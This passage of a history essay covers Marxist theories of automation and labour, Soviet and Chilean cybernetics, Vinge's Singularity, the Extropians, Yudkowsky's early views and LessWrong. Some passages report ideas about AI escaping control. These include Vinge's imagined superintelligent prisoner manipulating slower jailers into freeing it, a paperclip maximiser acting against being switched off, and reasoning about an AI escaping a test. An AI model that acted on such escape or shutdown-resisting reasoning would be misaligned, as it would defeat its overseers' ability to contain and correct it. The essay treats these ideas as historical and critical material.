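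Harry Braverman, an American who had worked as a coppersmith, took more from *Capital*. *Labor, Capital, and Machine* (Qin and Cheon, 2026) credits his *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) with reviving Marx's analysis of work after decades of neglect. Braverman argued that managers take the planning of a job away from the people who do it and divide what remains into small, repetitive tasks. The workers lose their skills and therefore their bargaining power.

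Much of the reasoning came from Charles Babbage, the English mathematician who designed mechanical calculators in the early nineteenth century. Babbage pointed out that a manufacturer who divides up a job can buy exactly as much skill as each part needs. Suppose a job takes two hours, only one of them difficult, and a skilled worker costs £20 an hour while an unskilled one costs £8. The whole job costs £40 if the skilled worker does both hours, but £28 if the unskilled worker does the easy one.

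Critics objected that Braverman idealised craft work and made workers look passive. Andrew Friedman pointed out that managers often allow workers some freedom because they need them to use their initiative. Michael Burawoy studied a machine shop where the men treated their piece-rate quotas as a game. They enjoyed beating the quotas, and the company got more work out of them without much force. These objections weaken Braverman's account of what workers do more than his account of what managers want.

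### Can machines create value?

In 1997 the philosopher George Caffentzis asked whether Marx's claim that machines create no value could still be true of computers. A computer can in principle carry out any mental procedure that people can write down as exact rules, so Marxists can't say that human labour is special because it involves thought. Caffentzis concluded that it is special because people can refuse to do it. Employers have to get work out of people who may strike, slow down or leave, a problem they don't have with machines.

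Caffentzis also thought that highly automated industries depended on badly paid labour elsewhere. The reasoning comes from the third volume of *Capital*. In a simple example, two firms each spend 100 a year and use up all their machinery and materials within the year. In both, the workers produce surplus value equal to their wages.

| Firm | Machinery and materials | Wages | Surplus value | Total value | Price at equal profit |
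| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mostly automated | 80 | 20 | 20 | 120 | 150 |
| Mostly manual | 20 | 80 | 80 | 180 | 150 |

If both sold their goods at their value, the automated firm would make a profit of 20 per cent and the manual firm 80 per cent. Investors would move their money into manual work until profits evened out at 50 per cent. The automated firm would then make a profit of 50, of which its own workers produced only 20. On this theory, a software company with few employees can be very profitable even though its computers create no value, because it collects surplus produced by workers in other firms. The theory also implies that if every firm got rid of its workers, there would be no surplus left.

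Economists have attacked this part of Marx. The two prices are equal although the labour values are 120 and 180, so labour time does not explain what either product costs. Marx had also left machinery and wages at their labour values, although firms would have to buy everything at the new prices. Economists can correct for that, but Ian Steedman argued in *Marx after Sraffa* (1977) that the correction makes labour values unnecessary, because anyone who knows the physical inputs and what workers consume can calculate prices and profits without them. John Roemer added in 1982 that the mathematics doesn't single out labour. One could also measure everything by the steel or energy needed to produce it, and "prove" that profit comes from exploiting steel or energy.

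In 1898 the Russian economist Vladimir Dmitriev found the counterexample most relevant to AI. He imagined an economy in which machines make everything, including more machines. If 100 machines can produce 110 in a year, their owner becomes 10 per cent richer even though there are no workers to exploit.

Marxists have replied in different ways. Heinrich and others who stress the social side of Marx's theory say that value is a relation between people who produce separately and then trade. On this view, Dmitriev's owner would have more machines but no new value, much as a gardener who eats home-grown beans has food but no revenue. Andrew Kliman argues that the supposed errors disappear if inputs and outputs are priced at different dates. G. A. Cohen gave up the labour theory, but thought workers could still complain of exploitation because they make the product and the owners take part of it,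 whatever determines its price.

Cohen's reply is the safest because it does not depend on a disputed theory of prices. But a Marxist who accepts it can no longer argue that full automation would abolish profit. Defining value socially preserves that conclusion only by changing its meaning, since Dmitriev's owner could live very comfortably without any value in that sense.

### Cybernetics in the Soviet Union and Chile

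In *From Newspeak to Cyberspeak* (2002), Slava Gerovitch describes how the Soviet Union condemned cybernetics and later endorsed it. In 1954 a Soviet philosophical dictionary defined cybernetics as a reactionary pseudoscience, and Soviet journalists accused it of reducing people to machines and offering American employers the prospect of factories without strikers. Meanwhile Soviet engineers were building computers for the military. After Stalin's death, three scientists defended cybernetics in the same philosophy journal that had published an attack on it, and in 1961 the Communist Party endorsed it in its new programme. The party was officially Marxist throughout, so Marxism can hardly explain both the condemnation and the endorsement.

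Viktor Glushkov, who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kyiv, wanted to run the planned economy through a computer network. From 1962 he proposed a main centre in Moscow, up to 200 centres in other cities and about 20,000 in factories and offices, all connected by telephone lines. Planners could then see what each enterprise had and needed without waiting for paper reports. In 1970 the Soviet leadership agreed only to a much smaller scheme. Benjamin Peters, in *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016), blames the plan's failure on rivalry between ministries, each of which feared losing control of its own figures. He finds it ironic that Soviet officials competed with one another when American researchers, funded by ARPA, cooperated on their network.

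The philosopher Evald Ilyenkov made fun of the enthusiasm for cybernetics in *On Idols and Ideals* (1968). Drawing on Marx, he argued that a brain does not think by itself, any more than legs walk by themselves. People learn to think by using things that other people have made, such as spoons, tools and words, and by sharing a life with the people who use them. Even a perfect copy of the brain would therefore not think. To make a thinking machine, an engineer would have to build a whole society of machines with its own history.

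Ilyenkov found his evidence at a school for deaf-blind children in Zagorsk, near Moscow, where teachers began by guiding a child's hands through everyday tasks. Four of its pupils went on to Moscow State University. In 1976 John McCarthy cited deaf-blind people to argue the opposite, that a mind with very different experience could still understand ours. Ilyenkov's critics pointed out that some of the four had learned to speak before they lost their hearing, so their success doesn't show that shared activity alone formed their minds. His argument is also harder to defend now that machines learn from the written record of human society. He could answer that reading about spoons is different from eating with one, but he could no longer say that machines have had no contact with human culture.

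In Chile, Salvador Allende's socialist government hired the British cybernetician Stafford Beer in 1971 to help it manage newly nationalised industries. Project Cybersyn sent production figures by telex to Santiago, where a computer checked them for unusual changes. Beer wanted factories to have a chance to fix problems themselves before anyone higher up heard about them. Eden Medina's history, *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011), describes the futuristic operations room with its seven swivel chairs, but also the late data and the factories that had barely joined. The telex machines proved more useful than the software. When truck owners went on strike in October 1972, officials used the machines to direct the few hundred trucks still available.

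The military coup of September 1973 ended the project before anyone could tell whether it would work. Fernando Flores, the official who had recruited Beer, spent three years in prison and then went to California. He and Terry Winograd wrote *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), which argued that computers could not understand language and that designers should use them to support communication between people. Flores is one of the few people who clearly brought experience of socialist computing to American debates about AI, though the book draws more on the philosopher Martin Heidegger than on Marx.

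### *The Eye of the Master*

Ilyenkov's belief that intelligence belongs to a society rather than a brain has a recent parallel in Pasquinelli's *The Eye of the Master* (2023). Pasquinelli argues that AI copies the way people organise work, and that what seems mysterious about it is only a very advanced automation of labour. Levant (2023), in *Matteo Pasquinelli’s The Eye of the Master*, praises the book for placing AI in a history of automation that began long before modern computers.

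The evidence is strongest for the earliest period. In the 1790s the French engineer Gaspard de Prony had to produce enormous mathematical tables, and took the idea of dividing the work from Adam Smith's description of a pin factory. A few mathematicians chose the formulas, a second group turned them into simple sums, and dozens of people with little mathematical training added and subtracted. Babbage described this arrangement in 1832 and explained that the calculating engine he had designed could take over the adding and subtracting, which would mechanise an existing division of labour. Marx read and cited Babbage, and applied the idea to machinery of all kinds.

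Pasquinelli then moves from calculators to neural networks, the kind of AI that learns from examples. He begins with the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that a market brings together knowledge no planning office could collect. In 1952 Hayek published a theory of the mind as a network of connections that classifies what the senses receive. Frank Rosenblatt, the American psychologist who introduced the Perceptron in 1957, cited this theory. The Perceptron was an early neural network that learned to sort images. It gave each signal from an image its own weight, added up the weighted signals, and compared the total with a threshold. When it gave the wrong answer, it adjusted the weights.

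A person had to decide which of the Perceptron's answers were wrong. Pasquinelli takes this to mean that the machine recorded social conventions and automated the work of looking and supervising. His title, *The Eye of the Master*, refers to the master who used to watch the workers. He also connects the Perceptron with psychometrics, the measurement of mental traits, and Rosenblatt had earlier built a machine to analyse psychological questionnaires. According to Monthly Review, the link to psychometrics is the basis of a strong argument about bias, because a machine that learns from human categories of race, gender or class will reproduce them.

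But Rosenblatt called his 1958 paper on the Perceptron a model of how information is stored and organised "in the brain". He was trying to copy the brain, though Pasquinelli can still argue that he misunderstood his own invention. Kohlbry (2024), in *Marc Kohlbry reviews The Eye of the Master*, notes that Pasquinelli himself accepts that AI takes its form from artificial neural networks, and complains that the book never shows concretely how relations between workers and employers led to particular designs. Marziali (2025), in *The Eye of the Master*, would have liked more about workers' movements and how people use these systems every day.

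In a review titled *The Eye of the Master*, Gamonal (2026), a professor of labour law, objects that Pasquinelli mentions the military only in passing. The omission is serious because the US Navy funded the Perceptron and the Defense Department funded most of the laboratories working on its rivals. Gary Hall's *30-Second Book Review No.3* mocks Pasquinelli's book by presenting it as the output of a prompt that instructs the writer to settle the politics of AI in advance by starting from a nineteenth-century theory of labour.

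Pasquinelli has shown that Babbage copied a division of labour, and today's models do learn from the products of human work. Neither fact implies that the structure of a neural network came from the factory. The citation of Hayek is a real link, but it is to a theory of the senses, which Pasquinelli connects to the organisation of labour mostly by resemblance.

### Data workers and office workers

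Companies still employ large numbers of people to prepare data for AI. In 2023 *Time* reported that workers in Kenya had earned less than $2 an hour for labelling descriptions of violence and abuse so that OpenAI could train a filter to detect them. Antonio Casilli's *Waiting for Robots*, published in English in 2025, argues that what companies call automation often moves work to people customers never see. This arrangement closely fits Babbage's principle, since a platform can divide a judgement into tiny tasks and buy each one wherever it is cheapest. It also fits Caffentzis's argument, although the low pay does not prove that AI companies' profits come from this work.

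Qin and Cheon want researchers who design workplace software to ask who gains from it. They think these researchers have paid close attention to how colleagues cooperate, but too little to what employers take from workers. Their article reviews theory and earlier studies, so it offers questions more than new findings. It recommends, among other things, studying managers, who choose the software, as carefully as the workers who have to use it.

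*Generative AI at Work* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, provides some of the best evidence on how AI affects workers' skill. They followed more than 5,000 customer support agents, some of whom started using an AI system that suggested replies. With the system, agents resolved about 15 per cent more problems an hour. Novices gained most, while the best agents hardly gained at all and the quality of their work fell slightly. The system had learned from past conversations, with extra weight on those of the best agents. Marx had written that the worker's skill passes to the machine along with the tool, and these economists, who are not Marxists, measured something like it. Braverman would have expected the novices to lose skill, but here they became better at their jobs.

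Berry (2025), in *Synthetic media and computational capitalism*, suspects that illustrators are faring worse because they now spend more of their time choosing and adjusting pictures that a program has made, which he says may deskill them. The outcome probably depends on whether clients still pay for the illustrator's judgement once the drawing costs almost nothing.

### If machines can do nearly all work

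Samothrakis (2018), in *Viewpoint*, predicts that AI will make people work longer. By his figures, people before the industrial revolution worked about 180 days a year for 11 hours a day, or nearly 2,000 hours. Early factory workers worked 69 hours a week almost all year, or well over 3,000 hours. Hours then fell from 1870 to about 1980, although machines kept improving. Samothrakis thinks hours will rise again because the labour movement is now too weak to prevent it. His figures suggest that laws and unions matter more than machines do. The pre-industrial estimate is shaky, since the study he cites for it is about English mining.

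Samothrakis expects this to last until machines can replace people completely and cost no more to produce and maintain. In 2018 he guessed that machines with human-like qualities were at least a century away, which already looks far too long for computer work. Marx's theory has a similar turning point. Unemployment pushes wages down, and low wages make machines less attractive, as with the English stone-breakers. But wages cannot stay below what a person needs to live. Once a machine does the job for less than that, workers cannot keep their jobs by accepting lower pay.

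Marxists disagree most about what happens after that. Readers who follow the Fragment see an opportunity. Negri argued for a guaranteed income, and the left accelerationists want to speed up automation to escape wage labour. Caffentzis expected capitalists to look for new workers to exploit, because in his theory there is no surplus without workers. Heinrich has no theory of collapse, and his reading of Marx gives no reason to expect automation alone to end capitalism.

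*Inhuman Power* (2019), by Nick Dyer-Witheford, Atle Mikkola Kjøsen and James Steinhoff, considers whether a machine that could do everything a worker does, including selling its own labour, might create value, so that capitalism could carry on without people. Caffentzis's test gives this idea some support, because a machine that could refuse work would pass it, though an AI system that only does what its owner wants would fail, however intelligent it was.

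Someone would also have to buy the goods. Berry describes music streaming schemes in which programs compose tracks and fake listeners play them to earn royalties for the organisers. By one estimate, up to 10 per cent of streams in 2021 were artificial. These schemes only redirect money that comes from human subscribers and advertisers. A whole economy of this kind would need another source of demand, though rich owners trading with each other could provide one.

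In 2011 the sociologist Peter Frase sorted the possible outcomes by two questions, whether there is plenty for everyone and whether people share it equally. The worst outcome, which he called exterminism, is a world of scarcity and hierarchy in which the rich no longer need the poor and kill them or let them die. This is a particular problem for Marxists, who have usually expected workers to win power because employers depend on them. In the Fragment, the workers must take control of the surplus. Their strongest weapon has been the strike, but a strike would put no pressure on owners who didn't need workers.

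## The Singularity and the Extropians

Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science fiction writer, also expected machines to take people's work. In 1993 he wrote that truly productive work already belonged to a steadily smaller and more elite part of humanity. He mentioned this as an early symptom of the Singularity, whereas a Marxist would have made it the main problem. He did not ask who would own the machines, because he thought they would soon be cleverer than any owner.

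Vinge first met the difficulty as a writer. His story "Bookworm, Run!" (1966) is about a chimpanzee with a computer linked to its brain. The natural sequel was about a person with the same equipment, but when he tried something like it, the editor John W. Campbell replied that Vinge could not write that story and neither could anyone else. A character far more intelligent than the author is harder to invent than one who is braver or richer, because the character would have ideas that the author cannot have.

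By the 1990s Vinge thought that all writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to keep to plausible science, felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once put superhuman beings millions of years in the future, but now their own extrapolations led to such beings within decades.

Vinge's novella *True Names* (1981) stops just short of the singularity. Its hackers meet in a shared virtual world, where they pose as warlocks and hide their legal names from the government. Federal agents catch one of them, Roger Pollack, and force him to investigate the Mailman, a newcomer who answers messages only after long delays. To fight the Mailman, Pollack and another hacker, Erythrina, seize a large part of the world's computers and briefly think on a scale no human has before. The Mailman turns out to be a security program that a government project had left running and that had kept growing. It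 answered slowly because it could not imitate a person at normal speed.

In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), Vinge found another way to write about a future with superhuman intelligence. The novel's laws of nature limit intelligence in most of the galaxy, so he could set characters there whom readers can understand and place superhuman beings called Powers further out.

### The 1993 essay

Vinge, in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, lists a column in the January 1983 issue of *Omni* magazine as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". He made the full argument ten years later at a NASA symposium, in the essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He thought greater-than-human intelligence could arrive in four ways:

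- Computers might become "awake" and more intelligent than people.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, might wake up as a single mind.
- The connection between people and computers might become so close that the users count as superhuman.
- Biologists might improve the human brain.

Vinge based his prediction of what would happen next on a comparison with evolution. Animals mostly adapt no faster than natural selection allows. People can imagine the results of an action before taking it, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. A machine that ran such simulations much faster still would outpace people in the same way and set off Good's intelligence explosion. Vinge said he would be surprised if this began before 2005 or after 2030.

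Vinge also described what people would see if he was wrong. Some researchers suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believed, in which case the computers of 1992 might have been ten billion times too weak to match a brain. Hardware would then stop improving in the early 2000s, because engineers would be unable to automate the design of anything so complex. Individual processors did stop getting much faster in about 2005, but total computing power kept growing, so the outcome mostly supported his prediction.

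His claim that nobody could prevent the Singularity is weaker. He argued that every advance in automation brings such military and economic advantages that banning it only ensures that someone else gets it first. Governments have sometimes agreed to give up a military advantage, as when they banned blinding laser weapons in 1995. But automation has a great deal of commercial value, which those lasers lacked.

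Vinge also did not think people could keep such a machine locked up. He asked readers to imagine being a prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly. A year of the prisoner's thought would take about half a minute of the jailers' time, and the prisoner would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that led to freedom. Vinge thought built-in rules like Asimov's would not help either, because rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less capable, and competitors would build one without them.

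Vinge had hoped that linking people to computers would be safer than building minds from scratch. Douglas Engelbart had earlier aimed to make people better at thinking, and Vinge suggested practical steps towards that aim, such as letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments. But he became less sure that this approach was safer. Enhanced people might form a "rather sinister elite", and humans evolved over millions of years to treat competition as deadly, so a machine without that past might be kinder.

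A slightly changed version of Vinge's essay appeared that winter in *Whole Earth Review*, a successor to Stewart Brand's catalogue, so his argument reached the counterculture's readers almost as soon as it reached NASA's.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist who had taken his doctorate at John McCarthy's laboratory, estimated in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) that matching the brain would take 100 million million instructions a second. He thought a computer could match the retina with about 1,000 million instructions a second, and he multiplied this by 100,000 because the brain is roughly that many times as large. He expected cheap machines to reach the full speed in the 2020s. The estimate depends on the rest of the brain working about as efficiently as the retina, and it doesn't cover whether anybody would know how to program the machine. Moravec had already written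 in *Mind Children* (1988) that people should welcome intelligent robots as their descendants.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a much larger audience with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which put the date at 2045. He also redefined the Singularity as a period of extremely fast technological change, based on exponential curves from many industries. Vinge had insisted that superhuman intelligence was the essential part, and that without it there would only be "a glut of technical riches".

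### Max More and the Extropians

The Extropians were the first organised group to treat this future as a goal. Max More, a British philosopher who had changed his surname from O'Connor, founded the magazine *Extropy* in California in 1988 with a law student who called himself Tom Morrow. A mailing list followed in 1991. The Extropians meant "extropy" as the opposite of entropy, the tendency of things to run down.

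More's early statement of principles had five headings: boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order. Members hoped to live indefinitely, and some arranged for a company to freeze their bodies in case medicine could one day revive them. The political principle was spontaneous order, Friedrich Hayek's term for arrangements, such as markets, that nobody has planned. Many Extropians wanted private law and electronic money beyond the reach of any government. In a later version of the principles, More replaced spontaneous order with "open society", which left room for people who were not libertarians.

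Several of the list's few members became important elsewhere. The programmer Hal Finney received the first bitcoin payment in 2009. Nick Bostrom, then a philosophy student, went on to write *Superintelligence*. The economist Robin Hanson argued in *Extropy* in 1994 that if people could copy human minds into computers, the copies would multiply until their wages fell to the cost of running them. Marx had described a similar pressure on wages, but Hanson did not think it justified abolishing the market.

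The Extropians also criticised Vinge. When Hanson collected comments on the Singularity in 1998, one contributor replied that nothing works perfectly, so power failures, breakdowns and angry neighbours would slow any runaway process. Another questioned whether the future beyond the Singularity was an opaque wall, arguing that ants can predict a few things about people without understanding them, so people might be able to draw simple conclusions about a superior mind. If such a mind were completely unpredictable, those who fear it would have no more reason to expect disaster than paradise.

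Ideas from the list soon went back into fiction. The British writer Charles Stross, who has said he read it in the 1990s, used its favourite subjects in *Accelerando* (2005), a novel of linked stories about three generations of one family. The book features uploaded lobsters, companies that run themselves, and machines that take the planets apart to make computers. Stross gets past Vinge's wall by keeping his human characters at the edge of events, running away from an economy they no longer understand. He did not share the Extropians' optimism, and in 2011 he published a list of arguments against expecting a Singularity.

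### Yudkowsky's first plan

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had skipped high school and college, read Vinge in 1996. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a message to the Extropians' list, Yudkowsky (1998) recalled finding, on page 47 of a library copy of *True Names*, Vinge's description of a singularity as "a place where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied". He decided at once to spend the rest of his life on the singularity.

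This is unusually good testimony of influence, though the sentence comes from Vinge's commentary in a 1987 collection named after the novella, not from the novella itself. McCullagh (2001), in the *Wired* article *Making HAL Your Pal*, reports that Yudkowsky was 11 at the time. Yudkowsky's message dates the discovery to a few months before his essay "Staring into the Singularity", which would make him about 16. His word for superintelligent beings, "Powers", also appears in Vinge's 1992 novel.

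In November, Yudkowsky (1996) announced the essay to the list in *Sites* with an "Interim Meaning of Life": "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" Not everybody there liked the tone. In *Sandberg 1, Yudkowsky 0*, Yudkowsky (1997) recalled a warning, credited to the Swedish transhumanist Anders Sandberg, that the idea could lead to "cultishness, and passivity". Yudkowsky had found it incredible that anybody could read about the Singularity and then sit back and wait, but conceded that Sandberg was right after a professor who had enjoyed "Staring" talked of retiring.

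In *The Plan to Singularity* (1999), Yudkowsky expected somebody to use nanotechnology, meaning machines built atom by atom, in a war that could sterilise the Earth. He thought a superintelligence could prevent this if it arrived in time, so he wanted a "seed AI" by 2010 and preferably by 2005. This program would start out less intelligent than a person and repeatedly redesign itself. Volunteers would write its core as free software, and an industry would grow up around it by selling AI that helped programmers find their mistakes. If American regulation got in the way, the project could move to Australia or China.

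Much of the plan was out of date within a year. In July 2000 Yudkowsky and his backers, chiefly Brian Atkins, created the Singularity Institute to build the seed AI with a private team. The same year he started the mailing list SL4, named for "shock level four", the top of a scale he had invented to measure how strange a future people could discuss calmly.

### From hastening to fearing

In the 1998 message, Yudkowsky accepted that a superintelligence might kill everyone, taking people apart for their atoms simply because this was efficient. He said his commitment would hardly change whether the relevant probabilities were 0 or 90 per cent, and asked whether it was so horrible for humanity to die "giving birth to something greater".

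Ten years later he reconstructed the argument behind this in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, whose title comes from one of the Lensman novels that also inspired Spacewar. It ran roughly as follows:

1. Either life has a meaning or it has none.
2. If it has none, no outcome is better than any other, so this possibility cannot count for or against any plan.
3. People should therefore act as if life has a meaning.
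4. Philosophers have failed for 2,500 years to find out what it is, so the problem is probably too hard for human beings.
5. A superintelligence could solve it, and would do whatever was right.
6. People should therefore build one.

Anyone who objected that the machine would destroy humanity had to mean either that destroying humanity was right, in which case the machine should do it, or that nothing was right, in which case the objection had no basis.

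In this argument, the expected value of building a superintelligence is p × V + (1 − p) × 0, where p is the chance that life has a meaning and V is the value of a superintelligence if it does. The second term is zero, so the expected value is positive however small p is.

In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, Yudkowsky recalls realizing in 2000 that people might prefer not to be killed even if life were meaningless. If D stands for how much they would mind, the second part of the sum becomes −(1 − p) × D instead of zero.

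Yudkowsky did not give up the plan yet. He reasoned that people with such preferences would have grounds to back a rival project, and it troubled him that Atkins, who was paying for the work, was probably one of them. So he began to design a backup morality for the machine, in case it could not discover the right one for itself. This resulted in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a very long analysis of how to make a benevolent AI. When McCullagh asked AI researchers about it, one said, "Worthless speculation. Call me when you have running code." McCullagh also quoted an older essay in which Yudkowsky had written, "If it comes down to Us or Them, I'm with Them."

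In *My Naturalistic Awakening* Yudkowsky accuses his 2001 self of finding new justifications for the same old plan. He dropped it in late 2002, when he stopped thinking that intelligence brings wisdom with it and began to see it as a physical process that pushes the future towards a narrow set of outcomes. Those outcomes depend on how the process is built, and very few of the possible ones include living people. Step 5 of his old argument had assumed that any mind which worked out what was right would feel bound to do it. Without that assumption, a superintelligence that killed everyone would do so because it was aiming at something else, not because it had discovered some deep reason to.

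*The Magnitude of His Own Folly* describes the other half of the change, when Yudkowsky says he understood that "Nature was allowed to kill me". He had defended haste as the best choice available, and he realised that the best choice could still be fatal. He concluded that he should not go ahead until he positively knew it was safe. This does not quite follow, because if nanotechnology were about to destroy the world, a risky AI might still be better than waiting. His conclusion depends on his other claim, that a machine built without full understanding would almost certainly miss the small target. Most of the later argument about AI risk has been about whether that claim is true.

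Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind two years later, raised a practical objection in the comments. He thought making an AI friendly would take longer than building the first powerful one, and that nobody could work on friendliness well without a concrete design. He concluded that a cautious project would probably finish second. Another reader answered that there was no point in finishing first with a machine that would kill everyone.

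Yudkowsky wrote these accounts to teach a lesson about reasoning, and he warned that he did not trust his memory of the 1997 argument. The older documents support his order of events. They also show that he had already considered human extinction in 1998, so his change of mind was more about whether anything could make up for extinction than about how likely it was. The institute's aim also changed from building a superintelligence, the purpose for which it was founded. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, later described the aim as reducing the risk of catastrophe from one.

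### Concern for artificial minds

Some transhumanists also worried about what people might do to the machines. In his essay, Vinge remembered I. J. Good proposing a "Meta-Golden Rule" that you should treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. Vinge said that he could not find the source and that most of his friends did not believe in the rule.

In 1998 Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, which was less libertarian than the Extropians. Its declaration supported "the well-being of all sentience", explicitly including artificial minds. In a later survey of members, about 70 per cent favoured rights for robots, subject to conditions, though this did not mean they thought any robot of the time qualified.

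By 2026 the question had influenced company policy. *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (Business Standard, 2026) reported that Anthropic would ban "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models from 12 November. The rule covers extreme cases and exempts ordinary frustration, dark fiction and research. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have any moral status. Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft's AI division, maintains that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. According to *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (TechSpot, 2026), he also called protecting model welfare "very dangerous", arguing that models that learn in training that their welfare matters will be very hard to control.

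Suleyman could accept the 1998 declaration and still reject Anthropic's rule, since he denies that the models are sentient. His argument about control is more troubling, because it would apply even if the models were sentient. But a rule about how users behave does not require anyone to train a model to value its own welfare.

The rule may not come from the declaration, because other people had the same idea much earlier. *The History of AI Rights Research* (Harris, 2022) quotes the philosopher Michael Scriven imagining societies for the prevention of cruelty to robots in 1960, and Hilary Putnam writing about the "civil rights of robots" in 1964. Norbert Wiener, in the same volume as Scriven, supposed that nobody would feel responsible for a machine's welfare. Harris also searched 270 academic publications on the subject and found Asimov's name in 71 and *R.U.R.* in 19. Researchers often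 seemed not to know of each other's work, which suggests that several of them reached the idea independently.

The case for a connection through people is stronger. Bostrom went on to direct the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where the philosopher Robert Long worked on whether AI systems could be conscious. In 2024 Long co-wrote the report *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* with Kyle Fish, whom Anthropic hired that year to study the welfare of its models. Transhumanist ideas could plausibly have reached the company this way, but this does not show that they led to the rule. Jeff Sebo, who works on animal ethics, and David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, also co-wrote the report, and Anthropic could have taken the same concern from either field.

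## LessWrong and the rationalist community

After Eliezer Yudkowsky came to fear superintelligence, he spent years writing about how to think. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, members of his mailing list, SL4, had exasperated him by failing to reason in ways he thought obvious, and he had tried without success to teach them probability theory. He went back to AI research, made less progress than he wanted, and decided he first needed to train people who could help him.

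He also thought untrained people would misjudge the danger. In a chapter drafted in 2006 for a book on global catastrophes, he pointed out that people judge how likely a disaster is partly by how easily they can remember one, and nobody can remember human extinction.

That November he began writing for Overcoming Bias, a group blog, alongside the economist Robin Hanson, whom he knew from the Extropians' list. He posted almost every day for about two years. In February 2009 his posts became the starting material for LessWrong, a site where anyone could post an essay and readers voted on it. LessWrong later mattered a great deal to the AI industry, though its audience was small, peaking at just over 15,000 page views a day.

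Readers call the essays the Sequences, and the e-book *Rationality* (2015) collects 333 of them. In its preface Yudkowsky says he did many things "completely wrong". His main mistake, he says, was to explain the theory of good thinking without working out how people could practise it.

### Bayes' rule, goals and paperclips

Rationalists treat a probability as a measure of how strongly a person should believe something, and they use Bayes' rule to change it when new evidence arrives. Yudkowsky taught the rule with a medical example in which 1 per cent of women have breast cancer. A test detects 80 per cent of cancers but also gives a false alarm for 9.6 per cent of healthy women. Of 10,000 women, 100 have cancer, and 80 of them test positive. Of the other 9,900, about 950 test positive. A woman with a positive result therefore has an 80 in 1,030 chance of cancer, or roughly 8 per cent. Yudkowsky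 reported that most doctors guess between 70 and 80 per cent.

Rationalists apply the same rule to AI, where it does less to settle disagreements. An AI system's escape from a test might be, for example, four times as likely if people will be unable to control advanced AI as it is if they will be able to. After such an escape, someone who had put the chance of disaster at 1 per cent should raise it to about 4 per cent, and someone who had put it at 50 per cent should raise it to 80 per cent. Both have used the rule correctly, but they still disagree because they started with different estimates. Doctors can get their starting estimate by counting patients, but there are no past cases of AI causing extinction to count.

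The community's second basic idea is that intelligence and goals are independent. Nick Bostrom named this the orthogonality thesis in 2012. For example, if a programmer reverses the sign of the score that a chess program tries to maximise, the program will use all its skill to lose. Yudkowsky's early plan had assumed that intelligence and goals were linked.

In a 2003 paper Bostrom imagined a superintelligence, the paperclip maximiser, whose top goal is to make paperclips. It has no grudge against people, but they are made of atoms it could use, and they might switch it off. It turns the Earth into paperclip factories and then starts on the rest of space. Most readers took this as a warning about careless instructions, as with the computer Colossus, which does its job too thoroughly. Yudkowsky later complained that they had missed the point, because he was thinking of a machine whose training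 had left it wanting something nobody chose, such as tiny shapes that happen to look like paperclips. Better wording would solve the problem of careless instructions but not this one.

The psychologist Steven Pinker starts from the same premise but reaches the opposite conclusion. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he argued that being clever is different from wanting something, so a clever machine need not want power. He also thought a machine capable of taking over the world would be able to understand what its owners meant. Rationalists answer that power is useful for almost any goal, and that a machine could understand its owners perfectly without caring what they want. These answers show that a takeover is possible, but not how likely it is. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), Pinker distinguished AI safety from AI doom.

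Hanson also had doubts. In a long exchange on Overcoming Bias in 2008, he argued that many firms would improve AI gradually and trade their improvements, as they do with other technologies, whereas Yudkowsky expected one project to pull suddenly ahead. If Hanson was right, people would probably see smaller failures first and have time to learn from them.

Yudkowsky also taught his readers to follow an argument even when they disliked its conclusion. In 2007 he asked whether it would be worse for one person to suffer fifty years of torture or for an unimaginably large number of people each to get a speck of dust in the eye. He chose the specks as the worse outcome, reasoning that enough tiny harms must add up to more than one enormous harm. Many readers disagreed, and some denied that harms to different people add up at all. The habit of following arguments to uncomfortable conclusions helped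 rationalists take AI seriously when it sounded absurd, but they still disagreed about it. In LessWrong's 2012 survey of about 1,200 people, nearly a quarter named an engineered pandemic as the most likely global catastrophe, and only about one in seven named AI.

### *Harry Potter* and Roko's basilisk

From 2010 to 2015 Yudkowsky published *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a free online novel of more than 660,000 words. In this version, Harry's adoptive father is an Oxford professor, and Harry investigates magic by experiment. On the train to school he gives Hermione a real puzzle from psychology. He tells her that the numbers 2, 4, 6 obey a rule, and that she can test other sets of three before guessing what it is. She tries sets that fit her guess, and they all pass. The rule is that the three numbers must be in increasing order, which she could have discovered only by trying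 a set she expected to fail.

The scene teaches confirmation bias better than a definition would, because the reader usually makes the same mistake as Hermione. The novel reached many people who would never have read an essay on probability. *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026), a hostile history of the community, describes it as a recruiting pipeline. The novel's hero is a lone genius who means to defeat death, which makes him a less useful role model for readers who would go on to work in offices.

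In July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko posted an argument that became more famous than the essays. Roko suggested that a future superintelligence, though built to do good, might punish people who had known it was possible and had not helped to create it. The expectation of punishment would give them a reason to help now. People who had never heard the argument would be safe, so reading it supposedly put someone in danger.

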